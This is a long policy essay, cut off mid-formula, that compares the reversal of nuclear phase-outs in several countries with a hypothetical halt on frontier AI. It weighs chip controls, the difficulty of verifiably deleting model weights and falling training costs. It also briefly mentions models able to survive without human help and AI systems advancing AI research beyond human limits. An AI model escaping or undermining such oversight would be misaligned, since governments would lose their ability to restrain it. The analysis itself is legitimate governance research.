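Belgium's parliament weakened its 2003 phase-out law several times before repealing it. Amendments in 2013 and 2015 gave the oldest reactors ten more years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government decided to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. The energy minister who handled the extension was a Green. The reactors' owner, the French company Engie, had been preparing to leave. To get its agreement, the state had to buy a half share in both reactors and take over responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste, for which Engie paid 15 billion euros.

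A new coalition took office in Belgium in February 2025, and in May parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out law by a large majority. Two more reactors still closed that year, Tihange 1 in September and Doel 2 in December, because nobody had prepared them to continue. The government now wants the reactors more than their owner does. It is trying to buy all seven, five of them closed, and would take on their staff and dismantling costs. World Nuclear News reported in November that the government and the owner still disagreed significantly on the price and had given themselves until 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a nationalization if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

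Spain is at an earlier stage. Its 2019 schedule had one of the two Almaraz reactors closing first, in November 2027. In April 2025 a blackout cut power across Spain and Portugal, and that autumn the plant's operator asked for more time. In August 2026 the Socialist government, which had set the schedule, extended both licenses to 8 June 2030, giving one reactor 31 more months and the other 19. The ministry cited high, volatile prices and "the vulnerability that comes with dependence on these fuels", according to Nuclear News' *Spain’s Almaraz operating license extended into 2030* (2026). The government kept the schedule's final date of 2035.

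The Socialists lost the election of 29 November. The conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox won 184 of the 350 seats in the provisional count, and both had promised to repeal the closure schedule, according to ECOticias' *PP y Vox suman 184 escaños en el escrutinio provisional* (2026). The People's Party also promised to process extensions for all five plants within 100 days. The two parties had not formed a government by the start of December, so the schedule still stood. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) ranks energy well behind matters such as housing costs among voters' reasons for changing the government, so the result is weak evidence of how many Spaniards voted for reactors.

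### Taiwan

In May 2025, the opposition majority in Taiwan's parliament raised the maximum life of a reactor from 40 to 60 years. The last reactor, Maanshan 2, still shut down days later, when its 40-year license ran out.

Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986 and wrote the goal of a "nuclear-free homeland" into an environmental law in 2002, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). Under President Lai Ching-te, in office since 2024, the party began to consider a nuclear restart. Then the war in the Middle East cut off much of Taiwan's gas. By the end of August 2026, the state power company, Taipower, had paid over NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) more for gas than it would have at prewar prices, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid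 energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026). Business groups pressed for a faster restart.

Taipower submitted its restart plan for Maanshan in March, ten months after the plant closed. The regulator finished reviewing the plan in September (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026), and the target date is 2028, according to the Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026). The opposition demanded that Lai apologize for the phase-out.

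In the referendum of 28 November 2026, 7.43 million people voted to use nuclear power and abandon the "nuclear-free homeland", and 4.56 million voted against. In the failed referendum of August 2025, only 4.34 million had voted to restart Maanshan. Local elections held on the same day as the 2026 referendum brought out many more voters on both sides, and the no vote grew faster than the yes vote, so the higher yes vote doesn't prove that opinion changed. The cabinet said it respected the result and would keep expanding renewable energy.

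### Switzerland and Italy

Switzerland has reversed an exit before. Its ten-year moratorium ran out in 2000, and in 2003, 58% of voters rejected an extension. By the end of 2008, utilities had applied to build three plants. The government suspended the applications three days after the Fukushima accident, and the ban on new plants followed.

Switzerland's present reversal began in 2022, when fear of a winter electricity shortage led conservative politicians and business people to start a popular initiative called "Stop the blackout". Albert Rösti of the right-wing Swiss People's Party became energy minister the next January. The government rejected the initiative but proposed a milder change to the nuclear law that would lift the ban on new plants. Parliament approved the change on 18 June 2026, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026), and the initiative's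 sponsors conditionally withdrew it. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a popular vote and claimed more than 131,800, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The ban therefore stays in force at least until the vote in February 2027. Even the alliance campaigning to lift it says that this "does not mean that a new nuclear power plant will be built".

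Italy is making its second attempt to bring back nuclear power. Berlusconi's government passed a law to do so in 2009, 22 years after the first referendum, but voters repealed it in a second referendum two years later. After Giorgia Meloni became prime minister in 2022, parliament asked the government in May 2023 to consider nuclear power, and the cabinet approved a bill in October 2025. The Chamber of Deputies passed it by 155 votes to 86 in June 2026, and the Senate by 81 to 51 in September (World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026)). The bill also provides for an independent safety authority. Once the government has written the detailed rules, companies would still have to propose sites. Italy has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors.

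### Sorting the causes

Timing helps to separate the pressures, since a cause can't come after its effect.

Gas prices explain the cluster of reversals since 2022 better than anything else. European gas cost about 20 euros per megawatt-hour before 2021 and briefly more than 300 in August 2022. Belgium extended its reactors within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. In 2026 the war in the Middle East pushed prices up again, and Spain and Taiwan responded while the parties that had chosen their phase-outs were in office. But gas prices can't explain Sweden's 2010 vote, and Yoon had campaigned against the South Korean phase-out well before the invasion.

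Blackouts seem to help the case for nuclear power, whether or not a lack of nuclear power caused them. In August 2020 a heat wave forced rolling blackouts in California, and two years later the state kept its last nuclear plant open. After the Spanish blackout of 2025, some people blamed the planned nuclear closures, although none had happened yet. An official investigation blamed errors at conventional power plants, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

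Climate targets gave opponents of nuclear power a respectable reason to change their position, though the targets rarely forced a decision. Sweden's Centre Party and Finland's Greens are both examples. The Greens, who had twice left governments over new reactors, came out in favor of nuclear power in 2022.

Ordinary party politics, in which the right restores what the left abolished, can explain at most some of the reversals. New governments reversed the exits in Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Italy, and a new government carried out the repeal in Belgium. But a Belgian Green, Spanish Socialists, Taiwan's Democratic Progressives and Moon's successors in South Korea all retreated from exits that their own parties had made or supported.

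Fear of accidents also faded, though its effect is the hardest to measure. In a June 2021 poll, a third of Italians favored reconsidering nuclear energy. In June 2026, 55% supported next-generation plants, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The questions differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Better evidence comes from 2009 and 2010, when gas was affordable. About a quarter of a century after Chernobyl, fear had faded enough for Italy, Sweden and Germany to all pass pro-nuclear laws within 18 months. Fukushima then revived the fear, and Italy and Germany reversed their laws within months.

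### How long the exits lasted

The table counts the years from each exit to the first law or policy that reversed it. It includes California because the state decided on its own to close a plant and then reversed the decision.

| Place | Exit | Reversal | Years | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2011, fleet shut down | 2014, energy plan kept nuclear power | 3 | 15 of 33 reactors back |
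| South Korea | 2017, phase-out policy | 2022, new president scrapped it | 5 | Fleet running, more reactors under construction |
| California | 2016, agreement to close Diablo Canyon | 2022, law to keep it open | 6 | Both reactors running |
| Spain | 2019, closure schedule | 2026, first closures postponed | 7 | All seven reactors running |
| Taiwan | 2016, phase-out policy | 2025, longer licenses allowed | 9 | None running |
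| Switzerland | 2017, new-build ban | 2026, parliament voted to lift it | 9 | Ban in force until the popular vote |
| Belgium | 2003, phase-out law | 2025, law repealed | 22 | Two of seven reactors running |
| Italy | 1987, referendum | 2009, law undone in 2011; 2026, second law | 22, then 15 | None running |
| Sweden | 1980, referendum | 2010, replacement allowed | 30 | Six of twelve reactors running |

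The exits of the 2010s lasted three to nine years and the older ones 22 to 30. Modern electorates may change their minds faster, but part of the gap arises because an exit from 2016 can't yet have lasted 20 years and the table leaves out exits that nobody has reversed, such as Germany's, now 15 years old.

Most of the reversals came when energy became expensive or scarce. Seven of the nine places reversed, or reversed again, between 2022 and 2026, although their exits began as early as 1987 and as late as 2019. The reversals would be more spread out if voters simply tired of an exit after a certain number of years. Belgium's phase-out survived 22 years partly because the country could buy cheap gas for most of that time.

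### From a repealed law to a running reactor

The word "reversal" covers four acts that differ enormously in cost.

| Act | Example | Cost | Effect on electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a ban | Belgium in 2025, Italy in 2026 | Almost nothing | None without further decisions |
| Keep a reactor open | Doel 4 and Tihange 3, Belgium | About three months offline for work on each, and shared ownership | Output continues |
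| Restart a closed reactor | Crane, Pennsylvania, 835 megawatts | $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt | Planned three years after the decision |
| Build a reactor | Small reactor in Italy, 300 megawatts | $3.5–7 billion, or $11,700–23,300 per kilowatt | Hoped for by 2035 |

The cost estimates for the small reactor come from the industry, according to ABC News, and exclude grid costs. On these figures, a new reactor costs six to twelve times as much per kilowatt as a restarted one. This explains why governments have readily extended licenses but built almost nothing. Michele Governatori of the Italian climate think tank ECCO expects the new Italian law to show that private investors have little interest in building reactors.

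Slow construction has also given opponents a second chance. Swiss utilities still had their three applications pending when Fukushima happened, and Italian voters overturned the 2009 law before construction had begun on any reactor. If a reactor took a few months to build, both countries would probably have new ones today.

### Reactors for data centers

Nuclear plants run day and night, as most data centers do, and technology companies can afford to pay more for electricity than ordinary customers. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of Three Mile Island's unit 1 in Pennsylvania for 20 years. The reactor, which stands beside the one that melted down in 1979, closed in 2019 because it was unprofitable. Its current owner, Constellation, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it in 2027. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for Duane Arnold, an Iowa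 plant that closed in 2020. Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois from 2027, when the state subsidies that had kept it open run out.

AI played a smaller part in two other American rescues. Michigan's Palisades plant closed in May 2022, and Holtec, which had bought the plant to dismantle it, decided to reopen it instead. Holtec relied on a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion and state grants, and arranged to sell the electricity mainly to rural cooperatives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the plant return to operating status in August 2025, but repairs delayed the restart past the end of the year.

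Diablo Canyon in California is the clearest American case of reversing a political decision to close a nuclear plant. In 2016 its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, agreed with unions and environmental groups to close the two reactors when their licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, supported the closure. As governor in 2022, with recent blackouts in mind, he asked legislators to keep the plant open. They voted almost unanimously to lend up to $1.4 billion and move the closing dates to 2029 and 2030. ChatGPT came out three months later, so electricity demand from AI can't have been the reason.

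Crane and Duane Arnold closed because they lost money, so Microsoft and Google mostly reversed commercial closures rather than political ones. AI has had more influence on political decisions abroad. The Taiwanese parties behind the November referendum argued that chipmakers and AI companies needed nuclear power, World Nuclear News reported. Italy's government cites data centers as one reason it expects higher electricity demand, and Spain's People's Party promised to secure grid connections for data centers along with the nuclear extensions. In these countries, AI's growth was one of several arguments, and it came after gas prices had already weakened the exits.

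These deals would complicate a rollback, because closing data centers could lead reactors to close too. Microsoft's contract pays for Crane's restart, so the plant's workers and the towns that collect taxes from it now have a stake in Microsoft's demand for electricity.

### What an AI moratorium would run into

Most of these pressures would build under a halt to frontier AI, and the first would arrive quickly. Belgium could leave nuclear power alone for years because its reactors kept running and its demand for electricity barely grew. Demand for AI is growing fast. Suppose it doubles each year, while better software lets the same chips serve 50% more a year. If a halt froze the number of chips, they could serve 75% of demand after one year, 56% after two and 42% after three. Companies would raise prices or ration use, and users would see the change on their bills. This would affect voters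 roughly as gas prices did, but it could happen without a war.

A limit on AI training would probably face requests for exemptions before it faced repeal. Belgium and Spain both postponed reactor closures while their phase-out schedules still stood, and each postponement was easy to defend on its own. Hospitals, drug companies and the armed forces would ask for larger models. Patients cannot know which drugs a halt has delayed, but their existing associations could campaign for an exemption. The medical benefits could then let people who had backed the halt change sides in good conscience, as climate change did with nuclear power. An exemption would also be harder to contain for AI than for a reactor. Spain's Almaraz plant produces only electricity, whereas a large model trained to study proteins might be good at much else.

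An American halt to frontier AI would face a second test at the next election, which is never more than two years away. In South Korea and Japan, the first change of government ended the nuclear exit. The American halt would be more vulnerable to reversal, because the companies it restrained would have more money and a stronger wish to resume than any utility in Belgium, where the state has had to press the reactors' owner to keep them running.

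It is harder to say when a halt on AI would face its equivalent of a blackout. A serious cyberattack carried out with a foreign model might persuade voters that their country needed better models for its defense, whether or not those models would have stopped the attack. Such an attack could equally strengthen the halt, as Fukushima strengthened the German phase-out. The effect would depend largely on whether voters blamed AI or their country's lack of it.

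Public fear of AI would also fade, perhaps faster than fear of nuclear power did. Chernobyl left an exclusion zone that people can still visit, and nothing like it exists for AI. A halt that worked would prevent incidents that might have kept people worried, and its opponents would cite the lack of incidents as a reason to end it.

A reasonable guess from these cases is that demands for exemptions from an AI halt would start within a year and a serious attempt at repeal would follow within two to five years. The lower end of the range for the exits of the 2010s seems the better guide, because prices would rise and the industry would push back from the start. The guess is crude, because a nuclear exit can last decades if nothing makes it expensive, and a halt adopted after an AI disaster would start with far more support than one adopted in a calm year.

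The terms of an AI halt would also affect how easily it could be reversed. Switzerland's nuclear moratorium ended because it had an expiry date and voters declined to renew it. Opponents of the country's later ban had to get a new law through parliament and now have to win a popular vote.

Lifting a ban on reactors produces electricity years later, if ever, but companies could start larger AI training runs within days of a government lifting a limit, because they would already have the chips, software and staff. Opponents would not get the second chance that slow construction gave the Swiss and the Italians. A halt that also stopped the production of AI chips would be slower to undo, since companies would first have to rebuild factories and supply chains.

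### Whether a temporary exit is a failure

The same history can be read as a success for opponents of nuclear power. They have lost most of the recent contests over laws, but much of the exits' effect on reactors remains. Italy's voters stopped nuclear power in 1987, and if the new law works perfectly, the country may have a reactor in 2035, 48 years later. Sweden last opened a reactor in 1985. Belgium repealed its phase-out only after three reactors had closed, and two more closed after the repeal.

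This reading fits AI better than it fits nuclear power in one way. The danger of a reactor stays much the same however long a country waits, so an anti-nuclear campaigner who wins 20 years and then loses has only postponed the risk. Many advocates of an AI halt want time to learn how to control more capable systems before anyone builds them. The median in the table, nine years, is about as long as modern language models have existed, counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design these models are based on. A halt that was reversed after nine years could still have given researchers enough time to learn how to control those systems.

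Whether a temporary AI halt helped would depend on two things we can't learn from nuclear history. First, researchers would have to make progress on safety with existing models, though some problems may appear only in stronger ones. Second, the halt would have to end gradually. If the computing power a dollar buys grew by 30% a year during a nine-year halt, the same money would buy about eleven times as much by the end, and better algorithms would add to that. Companies could then make in a few months an advance that would otherwise have taken years, leaving little time to notice problems. A government could raise the limit in steps, but it would face the same pressures that had ended the halt.

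## What made some exits permanent, and whether AI can be retired in the same way

Germany and Austria have kept their nuclear exits while other countries have been reversing theirs. Political support alone can't explain this in Germany, where the chancellor regrets the exit. The owners are dismantling the reactors and no longer have the right to run them, and much of the staff has gone. Restarting a closed reactor gets more expensive every year, whereas repeating the training of an existing AI model gets cheaper.

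### Why Germany has not restarted its reactors

Germany shut down its last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, in April 2023. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor two years later, said in March 2026 that earlier governments had decided on the phase-out and that it was no longer possible to undo it. "I regret this," he added, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

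While in opposition, Merz's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party had asked for a halt to dismantling at the last three plants until a newly elected government could decide their future, Regensburger Nachrichten reported. During the 2025 election campaign, Merz also proposed a moratorium on dismantling, according to Science Business. But the party dropped the plan after forming a coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD). "The SPD did not want that and we had to accept that," Merz said, Brussels Signal (2026) reported.

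The conservatives hold 208 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which wants the reactors back, holds about 150. Together they could change the law, but Merz refuses to work with the AfD, and the Greens and the Left Party oppose nuclear power as firmly as the Social Democrats do.

So although many conservatives regret the reactors' closure, on 6 May 2026 they joined the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party in rejecting an AfD motion for a restart. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026), the conservatives argued that dismantling was already far advanced, that a quick return was impossible and that the debate was for show. A similar AfD motion had failed in committee two weeks earlier.

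The Atomic Energy Act would also have to change. One clause ended each reactor's right to generate electricity, and another forbids licenses for new commercial reactors. Since 2017 the act has also required owners to dismantle closed plants without delay. Before then, they could seal a plant for decades before dismantling it, which would have preserved more of the equipment.

The owners of Germany's closed nuclear plants show no wish to restart them. In June a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that a restart was technically feasible and sensible. They conceded that the operators had "no interest", which they blamed partly on the legal separation of power generation from the grid (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). The managers believe other investors would step in if the law allowed it. Armin Willingmann, the Social Democrat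 who is energy minister of Saxony-Anhalt, disagrees. He said the state would find no business partners because the former operators had long since written off nuclear power (Umweltministerium Sachsen-Anhalt, press release, 2026).

By late 2026 the conservatives were talking more about new reactors than old ones. Economics minister Katherina Reiche, a Christian Democrat, favors small reactors that factories could build in series but rejects a return to the old plants. *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler* (Peters and Klute, 2026) acknowledges her position but argues that the exit can still be undone. Specialists in Reiche's ministry reportedly doubt that small reactors are ready for the market (ntv, *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW*, 2026). Markus Krebber, the head of RWE, has said that no private company could invest in them yet because no supplier will commit to a fixed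 price and construction time. In November the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a stronger role for nuclear power (Euronews, *Kernenergie als Lösung*, 2026). Small reactors let the conservatives support nuclear power without asking their coalition partner, the Social Democrats, for an immediate decision. Scheer (2026), in *Wiedereinstieg in Atomenergie ist teurer Irrweg*, expressed the Social Democrats' view, calling the proposals for a return absurd.

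### What a restart would cost

The published estimates come from the nuclear industry and its supporters, and AfD politicians have quoted most of them in parliamentary papers. In a Bundestag committee, they cited KernD, an association of nuclear suppliers and former operators. Rothweiler and Boutakoglou (2026) used a June report by the Radiant Energy Group, which worked with the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, in a motion to the parliament of Baden-Württemberg. *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke* (Schmidt, Holm et al., 2026) gives Radiant's total for a whole group of reactors. The last row is a comparison Jens Spahn, leader of the conservatives in the Bundestag, made in April when he suggested rebuilding the closed plants, according to papers of the Baden-Württemberg parliament.

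| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernD | One recently closed plant | €1–3 billion | About three years |
| Radiant | Neckarwestheim 2 | €1.7 billion | 47 months |
| Radiant | 12 gigawatts of closed plants | About €19 billion | A few years |
| Spahn's comparison | One new plant abroad | €30–50 billion | – |

Taz reported that in July the economics ministry dismissed conservative politicians' optimistic estimate that reactivating German plants would cost 10 billion euros, calling it not serious.

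Radiant's total is about 1,600 euros, or $1,900, per kilowatt. Restarting the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania is expected to cost the same, although its owners had left the main equipment in place. German owners have been cutting up that equipment in their reactors for years, so I expect the true figure to be higher.

The Greens go much further. In May they told the committee that an earlier Radiant study was pseudoscientific because it relied on newspaper articles and anonymous statements. They also said dismantling had gone so far that a restart would amount to building a new plant, which is plausible at some sites. Rothweiler and Boutakoglou also want to restart Philippsburg 2, whose owner blew up the cooling towers in 2020 and gave the land over for a power line's converter station. Radiant and Nuklearia say companies could modernize up to 14 reactors, including some that owners have dismantled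 more extensively.

No neutral party has established when a closed German reactor becomes impossible to restart. The Bayerische Staatsregierung (2025), Bavaria's state government, would not name a point and said only that a restart grows more expensive the longer dismantling lasts. It also said that a sound estimate would have to wait until parliament had changed the Atomic Energy Act, but parliament is unlikely to change the act without one.

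Staffing is less of an obstacle to a restart than it seems. In 2025 Isar 2 still had about 220 full-time employees and Gundremmingen just over 400, according to the Bavarian state government. The former managers point out that reactors of German or similar design still run in Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands, so people elsewhere know how to operate them. Germany also kept its uranium enrichment plant at Gronau and its fuel factory at Lingen, which the phase-out did not cover.

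Higher costs alone might not stop a restart. Suppose the 12 gigawatts ran for 8,000 hours a year over 30 years, and investors wanted the 7.38% return that Radiant assumes. Repaying 19 billion euros would account for about 17 of the 33 to 46 euros per megawatt-hour that Radiant estimates as the total cost. If the work cost three times as much, the total would be 66 to 79 euros. German wholesale electricity averaged just under 90 euros in 2025, though so much extra supply would lower the price.

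Investors would also need to trust German nuclear policy to hold for 30 years. Parliament changed the reactors' closing terms in 2002, 2010, 2011 and 2022, and a lender who knows that history will ask for much more than 7.38%. Radiant's schedule assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027, which no party in government has proposed. The next regular election is due in early 2029. If a new government immediately decided on a restart and Radiant's estimate of 47 months were right, the first reactor would return in 2033, after ten years offline.

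### Austria's unopened plant

Austria's exit faces much less pressure, because no Austrian household ever used electricity from Zwentendorf. After the owners gave up on the plant in 1985, they sold some of its parts as spares for German reactors of the same design. The regional utility EVN now owns the building and rents it out for training, and solar panels stand on the site.

Austria's 1978 ban was an ordinary law, which a simple majority could have repealed. In 1997 about 250,000 Austrians signed a petition for a nuclear-free country. In July 1999 parliament unanimously passed a constitutional law that bans nuclear weapons and forbids building nuclear fission power plants or starting any that already exist. Changing this law takes a two-thirds majority, and a third of the members of either chamber can demand a referendum on the change.

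Austria's constitutional ban on nuclear power came 21 years after the referendum, when no company wanted to open the plant and no worker depended on it, so it confirmed an exit that was already secure. Germany's phase-out rests on ordinary law and has so far lasted under a chancellor who regrets it.

### What holds an exit in place

Germany and Austria share several conditions that were missing where governments changed course.

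| Condition | Germany | Austria | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment destroyed | Owners dismantling every plant | Parts sold as spares | Taiwan: plant intact, restart plan ten months after closure |
| Skills lost | A few hundred staff at each site | No operating industry | Japan: utilities kept crews at idle reactors |
| Constitutional ban | No | Since 1999 | Switzerland: ban in ordinary law |
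| Cross-party support | All groups but the AfD vote against a restart | Unanimous in 1999 | South Korea: next president ended the phase-out |
| Owners moved on | No interest in resuming | Gave up in 1985 | Palisades, Michigan: owner decided to reopen it |

Destroying the equipment probably does the most to make an exit permanent, because it makes reversing the decision more expensive. An owner's unwillingness to keep running the reactors matters less than it seems. In Belgium, for example, the government is trying to buy the reactors from a company that wants to leave nuclear power.

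The political conditions for retiring AI permanently are unlikely to be met soon. No large democracy has cross-party support for a rollback, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to move on to. Even a constitutional ban might not last. The United States wrote a ban on making and selling alcohol into its constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. People still wanted alcohol, and anyone with sugar and yeast could make some. Nobody can make nuclear power at home. Running an AI model falls somewhere between making alcohol and generating nuclear power, since it takes expensive chips but not many of them.

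Destroying hardware would work better, since a ban on replacing worn-out chips would eliminate much of it over time. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Chips are also small enough to smuggle, so enforcement could require searching for hidden ones, which Germany does not have to do with reactors.

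Chip factories are the closest counterpart to a reactor industry. A handful of plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines from very few suppliers, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. If those factories closed, their skilled workers would disperse, as they did in the nuclear industry. But the most advanced factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so governments would be far more likely to monitor what they sell than to close them.

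### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It sorts 15 possible developments into four categories and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Category | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating the systems that monitor chips |
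| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods, including running a model for longer to get better answers | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | – |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | – | – |
| Politics | – | Public dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

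All five developments in the "almost impossible" column concern software or knowledge, and three of the four reversible ones are political. Germany's experience is nearly the opposite, since an election could change the politics but could not restore the demolished cooling towers at Philippsburg. The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and Barnett's institute campaigns for a halt, but it's hard to name a published algorithm that anyone has managed to withdraw.

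Dangerous models are central to the argument. Barnett says eight of the other 14 developments could directly lead to one, including better algorithms and losing track of chips. A model counts as dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help to build a system that could. Barnett does not put today's models in that group.

Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Use is much harder to control, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few chips in an office.

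Deleting a model would not ensure that it was permanently retired, because copies could survive. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers also make many copies during training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save its state repeatedly. An outsider might extract weights by measuring the physical behavior of the hardware, and a developer could keep a copy more easily. Barnett concludes that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem," so even an honest company could not prove to a suspicious government that no copy remained.

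Companies also have reasons to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. A model that has been removed from a company's website may therefore be more like a mothballed reactor than a dismantled one, and an engineer could bring it back in an afternoon.

A reactor is easy to switch off but very hard to restart after a few years of dismantling. A withdrawn AI model is easy to restore as long as one copy survives, while releasing a model's weights is as permanent as dismantling a reactor. German campaigners could lose for decades and still get the nuclear exit they wanted in 2023, 48 years after they occupied the site at Wyhl. Opponents of a particular AI model would have to win before its developer published the weights, because afterward they could at most make the model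 harder to run.

### How quickly old models become cheap

Better algorithms also lower the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If training a model takes N chips today and the yearly factor is g, then after t years the same result takes:

Chips needed = N ÷ gᵗ

The table starts from a model that needs 100,000 chips and assumes the same type of chip and the same training time.

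| Years later | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 a year | Factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 10 | 1 |

A project that needs a giant data center today would fit into an ordinary one within about four years at the slowest rate, and in little more than a year at the fastest. A government that had closed the giant data centers would have to keep lowering the size at which it inspects the others, and would eventually have to inspect equipment owned by universities and small businesses. Barnett therefore thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require restrictions on research too.

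In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a halt as something governments must build and maintain. They use the term "Off Switch" for the necessary laws, institutions and technical tools, including protection for model weights and unpublished methods. They think a halt might have to last for decades. Germany's phase-out needs no such system, because a half-dismantled reactor stays off without supervision.

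### Whether a field can fade

These calculations probably overstate how fast AI would recover from a long halt. The estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when companies were spending more and more on chips and researchers. If a halt took away the money and the large experiments, progress would slow, and the left-hand column of the table might be too fast. Barnett acknowledges that relatively few people can advance the most capable models. If they took other jobs, much of what they know about making a large training run succeed would be lost, even though their papers would remain.

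Neural network research has lost support before. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of simple neural networks in 1969, American funding moved to other approaches. The method behind today's AI models remained a minority interest until the mid-1980s, even though the published work was still in libraries. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi similarly argued that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for long enough, the practical skill would disappear and the bomb would be partly "uninvented".

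The American weapons program has since experienced this on a small scale. In the 2000s, engineers who needed to make a classified material called Fogbank found that few records of the process existed and nearly all the experts had left. They eventually made it again, after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in extra cost.

So a field can fade, but the same cases suggest that it comes back when someone funds it. Neural networks also survived because researchers in Japan and Finland kept working on them, much as engineers abroad still know how to run German reactors. If only one country halted AI development, people elsewhere would still have the skills.

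AI also depends less on what people remember than Fogbank did. Much of the know-how is in code that anyone can copy and run, and existing models can write such code and explain published methods to a newcomer. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would become much less effective once AI systems could do AI research themselves. After that, the field might still advance even if a government stopped all human researchers from working, as long as somebody had the weights and enough chips to run them.

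## Stopping alone while other countries continue

Germany and Italy closed their reactors while France kept its own, and both still buy French electricity. Each exit removed the country's own reactors and did little to anyone else's, which was enough for voters who feared an accident at a nearby plant. A national halt to frontier AI would do much less for voters who fear worldwide harm, since a dangerous model trained abroad threatens them as much as one trained at home.

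### Electricity from the neighbors

For about two decades Germany sold more electricity abroad than it bought. That ended in 2023, the year its last three reactors closed. In 2025 it imported 76.2 TWh and exported 54.3 TWh, according to the federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Net imports were 21.9 TWh, roughly 5% of German consumption and more than a fifth lower than in 2024. In the first nine months of 2026 imports and exports almost balanced, at 49.2 TWh and 48.8 TWh, according to The Munich Eye's *Germany increases electricity exports despite being net importer*. The first quarter had an export surplus of 3.1 TWh, the first since late 2023, according to official figures in APA's *Deutschland erstmals seit 2023 wieder Netto-Stromexporteur* (2026).

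Germany's regulator says traders import electricity whenever generating it at home would cost more, although supporters of nuclear power often cite the imports as proof that the country can no longer supply itself. Germany's largest supplier is Denmark, followed by the Netherlands and France, so only part of the imported power is nuclear. In those nine months Germany paid an average of 116 euros per megawatt-hour for imports and received 87 for exports, because it sells when its wind and solar output is high and buys when it is low. Reactors that ran day and night would probably have narrowed the difference.

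Italy has depended on its neighbors for much longer. Net imports covered 15% of the 311 TWh it consumed in 2025, according to Enerdata's *Italy records 41% share of renewables on electricity consumption in 2025* (2026). Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025*, which traces power back to the plants that produced it, attributes 9.3% of Italian consumption to nuclear reactors, all of them abroad. That share may be too high, because Electricity Maps counts larger imports than the Italian grid operator does. Scaling it down to the operator's figure gives roughly 5%. Italy's own reactors supplied a little under 5% when Italians voted in 1987. After almost 40 years without a reactor, Italy therefore gets at least as large a share of its electricity from nuclear power as it did then.

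Neighbors can also build new plants close to the border. Austria voted against opening its Zwentendorf plant in 1978, and in 2000 the Czech Republic started up the Temelín plant about 50 kilometers from Austrian territory. Austrian protesters blockaded border crossings. The two governments negotiated safety measures and a system for sharing information, and the plant kept running. Lithuania shut its Ignalina plant at the end of 2009, and eleven years later Belarus opened a plant about 50 kilometers from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Lithuania refused to buy the plant's electricity.

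The world's reactors produced about 2,670 TWh in 2024, slightly more than the previous record, set in 2006. Output had fallen by more than a tenth after Fukushima, mostly because Japan's reactors stopped. China made up much of the difference. Its nuclear output rose from about 70 TWh in 2010 to more than 400 in 2024, an increase of more than twice what German reactors produced in 2010. China is also building close to half of the reactors now under construction.

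### A rule for stopping alone

Whether any of this matters depends on what a country hopes to achieve by stopping. The following rule is a simplification made for this comparison and comes from no published source. A country gains by stopping alone if

s × R > C

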